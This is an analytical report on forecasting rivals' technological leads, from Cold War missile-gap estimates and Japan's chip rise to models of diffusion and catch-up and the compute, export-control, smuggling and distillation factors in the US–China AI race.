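#### The quarrel between the services

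By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on one forecast. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* described three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured the smallest, the CIA's director the middle one, and the Air Force the largest.

Money was part of the reason. Bird and Bird observe that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from a large enemy threat. The Air Force would have received most of the new missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so a low estimate suited them. Their estimates were closer to the truth, but that doesn't show they were less biased.

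The Army and the Air Force also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 places where the Soviets might have been deploying missiles. It confirmed only one, the test range, and classed four more as possible. The Army thought the lack of other confirmed sites was important evidence. The Air Force thought the searchers had missed the sites, which was possible because spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

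How much an empty search should change an estimate depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose an analyst starts out 75 percent sure that there is a large missile force, and that a search would miss such a force half the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) = 60 percent.

If the search would miss the force only one time in ten, the same calculation gives 23 percent. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The Air Force and the Army could therefore reasonably disagree about the same empty list, as long as nobody knew how good the search was. Even a poor search should have lowered the estimates somewhat, but in August 1960 the Air Force raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700.

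British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the true number of Soviet ICBMs because they made different assumptions. They did worse on shorter-range missiles, so their method was not better in general.

#### What the photographs added

In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended those flights over their territory. That August an American satellite in the Corona programme returned film from orbit for the first time. The pictures were blurrier than the U-2's, but according to Bird and Bird this one mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together.

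Broad coverage mattered more than sharp photographs, because the analysts had to show that something was absent. In September 1961, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reported good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The photographs ruled out many suspected sites. They also showed three missile complexes under construction, with launch pads like a new pair at the test range, so the analysts now knew what a Soviet missile site looked like. The complex furthest along had been started in the autumn of 1959 and was still unfinished.

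That spring, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had told his American and British contacts that the large missile force was a bluff. His word alone had not settled the matter, but it agreed with the pictures. The September estimate lowered the figure for the current Soviet force from 50–100 launchers to 10–25.

The forecast for mid-1963 was also based on much better evidence, because analysts could now calculate it from launch sites. They believed a typical complex had eight launchers. For the low figure, they assumed that the Soviets had six complexes under construction and would start two more by the end of the year. Eight complexes of eight launchers, plus about 10 launchers already working, comes to 74. For the high figure, they assumed twelve complexes and 25 working launchers, or 121. They rounded the range to 75–125, and the actual number was 91.

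The Air Force still dissented, and put the Soviet force in mid-1961 at about 50. It argued in part that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Penkovsky's account suggests instead that Khrushchev made threats because he had so few missiles.

### Japan's memory chips and the Fifth Generation

Unlike Nazi Germany with the atomic bomb or the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap, Japan really was ahead, at least in memory chips. American companies developed DRAM, the chip that holds a computer's working data, and dominated the market in the early 1970s. Japanese companies overtook them in the early 1980s and held roughly three quarters of the market later in the decade. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, stopped making DRAM in 1985. In 1988 Japanese companies had about half of the world market for all chips.

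Many Americans expected Japan to take the lead in computers next. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for machines that would run many logical inferences in parallel. The planners hoped that people could talk to these machines in ordinary language and consult them as experts. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the project could give Japan that lead, and called for a national American effort in response. The American and British governments both announced large computing programmes that year.

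The forecast had some basis. The same ministry had organised a joint research programme on chip manufacturing in the late 1970s, and Japan's rise in memory chips followed. But that programme improved a product that already existed and had buyers. The Fifth Generation project depended on research problems that nobody knew how to solve, and the evidence that it would succeed was mostly a published plan.

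By 1992 the researchers had built working parallel computers and a good deal of software for them, but nothing close to the machine they had described, and no important commercial product. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that special hardware had lost much of its appeal. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. People gradually stopped worrying about the project as the years passed without the promised results, rather than because of a single discovery like the photographs that had corrected the missile gap estimate.

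Japan's lead in memory chips lasted much longer, about a decade and a half. South Korea's Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s, but South Korea as a whole didn't pass Japan until the late 1990s. A forecast in 1983 that Japan would still lead in DRAM would have been right for ten years ahead but wrong for twenty. The United States regained first place in chips of all kinds in 1993, and Japan's share of that market had fallen to about a tenth by 2019.

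People still disagree about why Japan lost its position. Some credit American policy, meaning the 1986 trade agreement, which set minimum prices for Japanese chips, and Sematech, a research consortium funded by American companies and the government from 1987. Others point to the yen, which roughly doubled against the dollar in the second half of the 1980s, or to Japan's weak economy in the 1990s, when Korean companies kept investing through bad years. Another explanation is that personal computers needed cheap memory, while Japanese companies had specialised in very durable chips for mainframes. American companies, meanwhile, had moved into microprocessors and chip design.

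American policy is a poor explanation for what happened in DRAM, because the United States never regained the lead there. The minimum prices may even have helped Korean companies, which could sell below them. The move into microprocessors is a better explanation for the American recovery in total sales, though it doesn't explain why Japanese companies failed to follow. The currency, the economy and the change in demand all hurt Japan in the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

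Americans had mostly treated the rivalry as a contest between the United States and Japan. But South Korea, which few people were watching in 1983, overtook Japan in memory chips.

### Famous failures and the base rate

These cases show some of the ways estimates of a rival's technology go wrong, such as treating what a rival could build as what it planned to build, or trusting the wrong one of two conflicting facts. They can't show how often estimates go wrong, because writers choose them for their errors and leave out estimates that proved right. The old surveys of pioneering companies had a similar flaw, since they left out the companies that failed.

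These cases don't establish whether forecasters tend to overrate or underrate rivals. The Allies overrated Germany's atomic bomb program, and the Americans overrated the Soviet missile force and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, but they underrated the Soviet bomb program. The missile gap should also count as one error rather than five or six, since each estimate started from the one before and inherited its assumptions.

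The same archives contain accurate forecasts that few people remember. In February 1960 the CIA and the other agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 250 launchers by mid-1961 for medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe. In September 1961 the CIA reported that new information strongly supported its figures for these missiles, and put the force at about 250 to 300. The February 1960 document also contained the mistaken forecast for long-range missiles. The agencies had much more evidence about the shorter-range missiles, which the Soviets had been testing for years and had already deployed.

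Estimating how often such forecasts fail would require choosing a series of them before looking at the results, then scoring every one. The August 1958 estimate would be a good place to start, because the CIA gave dates in it for more than a dozen missile systems and a list of feats in space. The CIA thought the Soviets could hit the Moon with a rocket in 1958 to 1959 at the earliest, and they did so in September 1959. Its earliest dates for both a manned satellite and a soft landing on the Moon were 1959 to 1960. Yuri Gagarin flew in April 1961, and the Soviets made a soft landing in 1966. These were the earliest possible dates rather than the most likely ones, so only an event that came before its date would count as a miss.

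## How a follower catches up with a leader

When the CIA's analysts estimated the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb, they made little allowance for diffusion. Anyone who forecasts a catch-up date has to estimate both diffusion and the follower's own research, because they behave differently as the follower gets closer. Diffusion ends once the follower draws level, because the leader then knows nothing that the follower doesn't, but the follower's own research can continue at the same pace.

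### If the leader stops

Gan turns this difference into a formula. Let *G* be the capability gap, *a* the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Then

follower's pace = a + δG

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this pace. Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after *t* months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

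Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

The ratio δG₀/a, which Gan calls *u*, compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much.

Nobody can observe *a* or *δ* directly, but the lag provides a clue. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both sides were moving at a + δG₀, so the lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an equation in *u* alone:

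catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

For a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the left side is 2 and *u* is about 3.9. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress is u/(1 + u), or about 80 percent. The catch-up formula then gives a *δ* of about 13 percent a month.

These values can complete the example from the start of the report, in which the leader stood at 112 points, the follower stood at 104, and both were adding 4 points a quarter. The follower's own research would supply 0.27 points a month and diffusion 1.06. If the leader stopped at 112, the follower would progress like this:

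| Months after the halt | Gap (points) | Follower's pace (points a month) | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.33 | 80% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.90 | 70% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.27 | 0% |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in six months and needs another six for the rest.

The 80 percent is calculated from two of the AI Futures Project's judgements, the lag and the catch-up time, rather than measured, and it changes a lot with them. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a lag of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight months implies 58 percent. Citing the 80 percent as evidence that Chinese developers depend on American work would be circular, because the AI Futures Project chose a catch-up time longer than the lag because it already believed that they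 do.

There is some reason to think that 12 months is too long. In Gan's fuller model, compute keeps growing and better AI speeds up research. That model gives a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time only if the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so a country could reach 13 percent with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. But the AI Futures Project has put America's compute at only about five times China's, which would give China roughly 45 percent of the leader's pace. For a follower at 42 percent, also six months behind, Gan calculates a catch-up time of 7.6 months. Twelve months could still be right if China uses its chips less productively or spreads them over too many projects, but a forecaster who relies on that figure should say which of these they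 are assuming.

### If the leader keeps moving

Now let the leader advance at a steady pace *v*. The gap grows by *v* each month and shrinks by a + δG, so it moves toward the level at which these are equal:

G* = (v − a) / δ

The follower gains ground when the gap is wider than G*, because it has more to borrow, and slips back when the gap is narrower. In the example, *v* is 1.33 points a month and G* is 8 points, so the follower stays 8 points, or six months, behind as long as both continue.

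Suppose the same follower had started 20 points behind. At first it adds 2.9 points a month, more than twice the leader's pace, and within a year it cuts the gap to 10.4 points. Progress then slows. In the model, the follower is still 8.4 points behind after another 13 months, when the first year's trend would have closed the gap, and the gap never falls below 8. The follower gains quickly at first because it is so far behind, so its fast catching up is no evidence that it will overtake the leader.

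A follower can pass the leader only if its own research rate, *a*, exceeds the leader's rate of progress, *v*. Otherwise, more diffusion (a larger *δ*) brings the follower closer but never puts it ahead. In the example, the leader would have to slow from 1.33 points a month to less than 0.27 before the follower could pass it.

A steady lag can just as easily make the lead look more secure than it is. A follower that makes all its progress through its own research can trail by the same margin as one that borrows from the leader, but it would eventually overtake a leader that slowed even slightly. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs to know how fast the follower progresses when it has little to borrow, either because the gap is already small or because something has interrupted the spread of the leader's technology.

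In the model, the lag can stay much the same while the gap in points changes a great deal, because a wider gap gives the follower more to borrow. Once the gap has settled, the lag equals G*/v, or (1 − a/v)/δ. If the leader in the example permanently doubled its pace, the gap would grow from 8 points to 18, but the lag would rise only from six months to just under seven. However fast the leader moved, the settled lag could not exceed 1/δ, or about seven and a half months.

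If the leader halved its pace, the follower would have less to borrow and would eventually slow to the same pace. The AI Futures Project expects limits on American developers to slow China in this way. The leader would stay ahead by only 3 points, and if it then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of 12. A leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely and still lose much of the time it would have to respond if something went wrong.

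All this assumes that diffusion closes a constant share of the gap and flows only one way. A real leader also learns from its followers and can restrict what they learn from it. A larger problem is that *a* and *v* don't depend on who is winning, although companies and governments decide how hard to try partly based on their position in the race.

### When a small lead makes the follower give up

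In a patent race, the first company to make a discovery takes most of the reward. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can decide such a race. In their first model, two companies pay the same amount each month for research, and a company's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent. The prize is big enough to support one company's research, but if both stayed until the end, both would expect to lose money.

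The company that starts later drops out immediately, even if it is only a day behind. As the companies gain experience, their chances improve, until one of them would expect a profit even if its rival stayed in. The leader always reaches this point first, say in month 20. It will then stay whatever happens, so the follower, which still expects a loss, has to quit. Early research pays off only for a company that continues, so a follower that expects to quit in month 20 has no reason to pay for month 19. The same reasoning applies to month 18 and every month before it, so the follower quits at the start.

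The follower quits even though it could still have won by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that to stay in the race, it needs a chance of becoming the favourite. It never has one in this model because the leader always has more experience.

They then split the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and a finished design. The trailing company can now make the preliminary invention first, in which case its chance of winning jumps and the former leader may quit. They call this leapfrogging. Depending on the costs and the odds, a follower may drop out at the start, try for a limited time, or keep going unless the leader completes the first stage early enough. Leapfrogging can also happen if each company sees its rival's efforts only after a delay, because the follower can speed up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to nothing, a tiny lead becomes decisive again.

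Secrecy can therefore help a follower, but it can also help the leader. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies whose newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment. They find that a longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can react. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, go further and let each competitor's private information change during the race.

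A follower can also be discouraged without giving up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers, models races in which effort makes progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The leader works harder than the follower, so its lead tends to grow, and both work hardest when they are close together. In Gan's model, by contrast, a follower speeds up as it falls further behind.

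Which of these is closer to AI depends largely on whether coming second is profitable. In the 1983 model, the follower quits because research isn't profitable for both companies. If it were, a head start would deter nobody. The developer of the second-best AI model can still sell it, and a government may support a national developer that loses money. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and that development costs nothing. In both of the main equilibria they study, a company that is behind keeps racing. The prize would be much more like a patent, and followers would be more likely to quit, if training became so expensive that only a few developers could afford it, or if investors expected whichever company first automated AI research to take nearly the whole market.

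### Why a leader may hurry or wait

A follower's chances also depend on how much the leader wants the next product. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an established company has more reason than a challenger to develop it first. Suppose the established company earns 100 a month from its current product and would earn 130 if it alone sold the new one. If a challenger develops the new product first, competition lowers prices, and the established company earns 50 and the challenger 40. Being first is then worth 80 a month to the established company (130 minus 50) but only 40 to the challenger. The established company would outspend the challenger even if it never sold the new product, because keeping its current earnings would still be worth 50 a month (100 minus 50).

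Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion the following year. In her model, nobody knows when the discovery will come, and the new product can be so much better that whoever makes the discovery takes the whole market. Suppose that market is worth 130 a month. The challenger earns nothing until it makes the discovery, so it gains 130 for each month saved. The established company already earns 100 a month from its old product, so it gains only 30. The challenger therefore does more research and is more likely to win.

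The disagreement depends on how certain the leader is that a rival will soon have the new product. If a rival is sure to have it next month, the leader is about to lose the income from its old product anyway, so protecting that income is no reason to wait. If the date is uncertain and could be years away, the leader has more reason to wait. A leader that believes its lead will last may therefore move more slowly and shorten the lead. It can also lose ground this way even if its beliefs about its rivals are correct.

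Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon (1993) applied a related idea to countries in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*. In their model, the leading country has years of experience with an old technology, which makes it productive and raises its wages. A new technology is at first less productive than the old one is in experienced hands, so companies in the leading country sensibly ignore it. A poorer country has lower wages and less experience to give up, so its companies adopt the new technology, improve with practice, and eventually overtake the leader's. The model was meant to explain why Britain overtook the Netherlands and was later overtaken by the United States and Germany.

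Such a lead change requires a large difference in wages, a new technology that starts out worse but can become much better, and old experience that doesn't help much with the new methods. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet in AI. So far, the chips, data centres and engineers a company assembled for one generation of models have mostly been useful for the next. A new approach that needed much less compute or a different kind of chip would make leapfrogging more likely. Forecasters would then get little warning from measurements of the gap under the old approach, because both countries would be starting from nearly the same place.

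### When copying is hard

How much a follower can borrow depends on the technology. Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying them is much harder than it was a century ago. A modern weapon has many parts that affect one another, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work together comes from the experience of engineers and factories rather than from blueprints. In Gan's model, this means *δ* has fallen.

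Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany had comparable ships within a few years. A century later, China tried to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China had access to far more information about foreign technology than imperial Germany did, including material its hackers had stolen from American contractors. But its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service only around 2017. Early J-20s used Russian engines, and Gilli and Gilli judged the aircraft inferior to the F-22.

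Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh published critical replies in the same journal later in 2019. Two cases are thin evidence for a century-long trend, and these two differ in more than weapon complexity. Germany was one of the world's strongest industrial powers in 1906, while China's aircraft industry had started from far behind. A follower can also reduce a leader's advantage without copying the weapon, for example by building missiles that threaten the bases a fighter flies from.

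The argument applies only partly to AI. A developer that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on suitable chips without knowing how to train it, whereas someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to know how to build it. But training a better model takes experience that is hard to steal, so a follower may copy today's models quickly and still be slow to develop better ones. In the formal model, *δ* would be high and *a* low, so the follower would stay close behind without overtaking.

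### A test on AI leaderboards

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) tested whether AI developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ratings run from March 2024 to September 2026 and cover eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. In that period, 12 developers' top-rated models changed a total of 106 times. For each change, they compared the new model's improvement in each category with the old model's distance from the best rival.

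A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, after adjusting for each developer's usual improvement in a category and each category's progress that quarter. This is a coefficient of 0.48, with a standard error of 0.117 and a 95 percent range from about 0.25 to 0.71. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

Regression to the mean could produce some of this, because a score that is too low by chance exaggerates both the gap and the later improvement. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate barely changed. They also split about 116,000 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models separately on each. No model had improved between the halves, so the resulting coefficient of about 0.10 was due to chance alone, and it is far too small to explain the 0.48.

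The coefficient of 0.48 describes the change from one top model to the next, so it does not measure *δ*, which is a share per month. There is also little sign in the data that the developers were borrowing from the leader. If they were, a stronger rival should predict a stronger next model. When the researchers separated each gap into the developer's own old score and the best rival's score, the coefficient on the rival's score was −0.08, with a range of about −0.31 to 0.15. That range still allows for some diffusion, especially since developers that release models at about the same time face much the same best rival, which leaves few useful comparisons. But the result fits better with developers repairing their own weak spots.

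When the researchers compared categories within the same release, the coefficient rose to 0.95. A new model therefore tends to lose nearly all of its predecessor's unusual weaknesses. A developer could correct these weaknesses and still be just as far behind the leader overall.

The study covers 12 of the 59 organisations in the full ratings. To be included, a developer needed at least four changes of top model, each with ratings at least 56 days after release. A developer that fell behind, became discouraged and stopped releasing models would be missing, so the study can't show whether large gaps make some developers give up. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show what caused the improvements. It doesn't test whether a follower that catches up goes on to overtake the leader.

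The ratings as a whole moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53 percent, and the number of developers within 100 points of the top rose 2.4 times. In the paper's theoretical section, gaps can shrink to zero, but one condition is that further investment brings diminishing gains, so that even the leader slows down. If the leader keeps its pace, the gap could stop narrowing well short of zero, as it does for the follower that starts 20 points behind.

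## What could make a lead in AI last

A follower can borrow a great deal from a leader without ever passing it, as long as the leader advances faster than the follower's own research. People who expect the American lead in AI to last point to American computing power, secrecy about models and methods, and AI systems that may soon do much of the research themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adds that customers who have built a company's models into their software find it expensive to switch. That protects the company's sales, but it doesn't stop a follower from building a better model.

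### How much lead computing power buys

America has a large advantage in computing power by any count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates, puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about seven to one. The AI Futures Project's figure was five to one, and Abiri cites one of about ten to one.

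Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Epoch's work on smuggling implies that all of China had about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI alone. These estimates could be off by hundreds of thousands of chips, and the Chinese figure leaves out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

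A developer can use extra chips to train larger models, run more experiments, or run more copies of a finished model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its total compute to run models for users.

A large ratio buys a fairly short lag, because the leader's computing power was itself much smaller not long ago. Epoch finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Developers also learn to do more with each chip. Abiri cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or about 3.2 times a year. If both trends hold, the leader's effective compute (the number of chips multiplied by how well it uses them) grows about eightfold a year. A follower with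 a fraction 1/R of the leader's effective compute is then behind by

lag = ln(R) / ln(8) years

With R at 7, the lag is about 11 months. This calculation is rough, because it uses an old figure for efficiency and assumes that both countries know the same methods and put the same share of their chips into their best model. But the result is not far above the average of seven months that Epoch measured, and it helps explain how China can be so close in models despite being so far behind in chips. Abiri treats the narrow gap as a sign that America's tenfold advantage in resources has achieved little. On this calculation, a tenfold advantage should produce a lead of only about 13 months.

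Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, a lead is also hard to lengthen by this route. Doubling the lag from 11 months to 22 would take a ratio of 49 to one. A ratio that keeps growing helps the leader more. If China's stock of chips stopped growing while America's kept growing 2.5 times a year, and both countries kept improving their methods, the lag would lengthen by about five months every year.

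Efficiency gains are the usual reply to the argument from compute. Chan describes how Chinese developers, short of chips, have turned to designs that use only part of a model for each word, and to less precise numbers that take up less memory. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for $6 million, when American competitors had spent roughly $100 million. Abiri notes that the full development cost was probably much higher. Such methods let a follower reach last year's frontier cheaply, but the leader can adopt them too and, with more chips, go further. Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if the follower keeps them to itself, the leader is slow to adopt them, or extra computing power no longer helps the leader much.

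### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The best argument that these controls will preserve the lead is that China can't make enough chips of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The 2028 estimate follows from projections that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

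Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, or 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese chips also come with software that Epoch calls bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

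Critics answer that the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia held at least 90 percent before 2023. He expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Abiri cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But research spending and patents are inputs to chipmaking, and a larger share of a market that Nvidia can barely enter doesn't show that China has enough chips. Epoch's projection suggests that Huawei will still be losing ground to Nvidia in 2028. The critics may be right about the 2030s, but that matters only to forecasters who expect the decisive moment to come that late.

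So far, smuggling has weakened export controls more than Chinese chipmaking has. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

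Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, which was generally legal until the United States restricted it in November 2026. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with advanced computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computers abroad.

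A longer interval between releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose every Moonshot release arrives five months behind the frontier. If releases are six months apart, Moonshot's lag grows to 11 months just before the next one and averages eight; if they are a year apart, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. China's national lag would grow less if another developer released a strong model in between. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thinks the rule will hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than developers that already train partly on Chinese chips.

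Chan told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. So far the evidence is mostly what insiders expect, but Z.AI has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. It released a smaller model instead and claimed that a new design made this model as good as much larger ones.

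A lead that depends on export controls lasts only as long as the controls do. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A forecaster who expects the controls to preserve the American lead is therefore also predicting that the US government will keep them in place.

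### Keeping models and methods secret

A developer can lengthen its lead by using a new model internally, or giving it only to selected customers, before releasing it to everyone. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. If followers learn only from public models, each month of withholding eventually adds a month to the true lag in the catch-up model from the previous section, while the lag behind public models stays the same. But the developer gives up sales by withholding a model, and may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner.

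Once a model is public, followers can distil it. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing this in violation of American companies' terms of use. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

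Beijing rejected the accusations and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Moonshot has also denied that its Kimi K3 model's gains came from distillation, and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

Even if the agencies are right about how much the companies took, that doesn't show how much the companies gained. Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens of general text, where billions more would make little difference. They then refine it for particular tasks with far less data, and answers from a stronger model can help a lot at that stage. Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese developers have published real innovations of their own. Distillation is probably not "the core" of their strategy, though it may be more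 than a "supplement".

The best evidence on whether distillation matters would come from seeing what happens when it becomes harder, and the first reports suggest that it does matter. Reuters's sources say that better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Z.AI and Moonshot, and that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. If so, safeguards at one or two companies protect only their lead over the best model that followers can still copy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. Uren (2026), writing in a cybersecurity newsletter, doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan would trouble Chinese developers much.

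Researchers also take knowledge with them when they move. Abiri notes that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates, and argues that frequent job changes spread what they know. Qian replies that relatively few have gone back. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. These figures are good evidence against a general brain drain, but a follower may need only a few people who know which methods worked. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned from the United States.

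Staff who change employers probably narrow the gaps between American companies more than the gap between the United States and China, because changing jobs within California is much easier than moving to Beijing. This is one reason to expect a developer's lead to be shorter than its country's. Open publication also helps followers, but it helps the leader too, because Chinese developers publish detailed reports and release models that anyone can download. American developers can read about a Chinese efficiency gain as soon as it is published, while many of their own methods stay private.

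### AI that does AI research

The argument for a decisive lead depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research. If each model helps build a better one, progress accelerates, and a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability.

Suppose a leader doubles its pace every six months. In the table, the first follower stays exactly six months behind. The second also starts six months behind, but at each level of capability it moves half as fast as the leader did at that level.

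| Month | Leader's score | First follower's score | Gap | Second follower's score | Gap | Second follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 97 | 3 | 6 months |
| 6 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 98 | 8 | 9 months |
| 12 | 118 | 106 | 12 | 100 | 18 | 12 months |
| 18 | 142 | 118 | 24 | 102 | 40 | 15 months |
| 24 | 190 | 142 | 48 | 106 | 84 | 18 months |

The first follower falls from 3 points behind to 48 without losing a day. It is always slower than the leader is at that moment, but it repeats the leader's progress on schedule. The lag grows only if the follower is slower than the leader was when the leader stood at the same level:

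monthly growth of the lag = 1 − (follower's pace now / leader's pace at that level)

The second follower moves at half the leader's pace, so its lag grows by half a month (1 − 0.5) every month. Having fewer chips could make a follower this slow. If four times the compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, a follower with a quarter of the leader's chips would move at half the leader's pace.

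Diffusion works against this. If it closed 13 percent of the gap each month, as in the earlier example, the lag would stay below seven and a half months even if the leader kept accelerating. For the lag to reach 18 months, diffusion would have to close less than about 6 percent of the gap each month. So faster research alone widens the leader's gap, but the lag grows only if the leader also keeps most of what it learns to itself.

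A leader with more chips could regain its lead even after its best model was stolen. Suppose a follower with a seventh of the leader's chips stole the model and caught up. It could run only a seventh as many copies of the model to do research. On Gan's assumption, it would then progress at about 38 percent of the leader's pace. If it could take nothing more from the leader, it would be six months behind again within ten months.

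All of this depends on how much AI speeds up research, which a laboratory's own reports can easily exaggerate. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. Experiments that need scarce chips may be in the unchanged half. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to prefer measured results to impressions.

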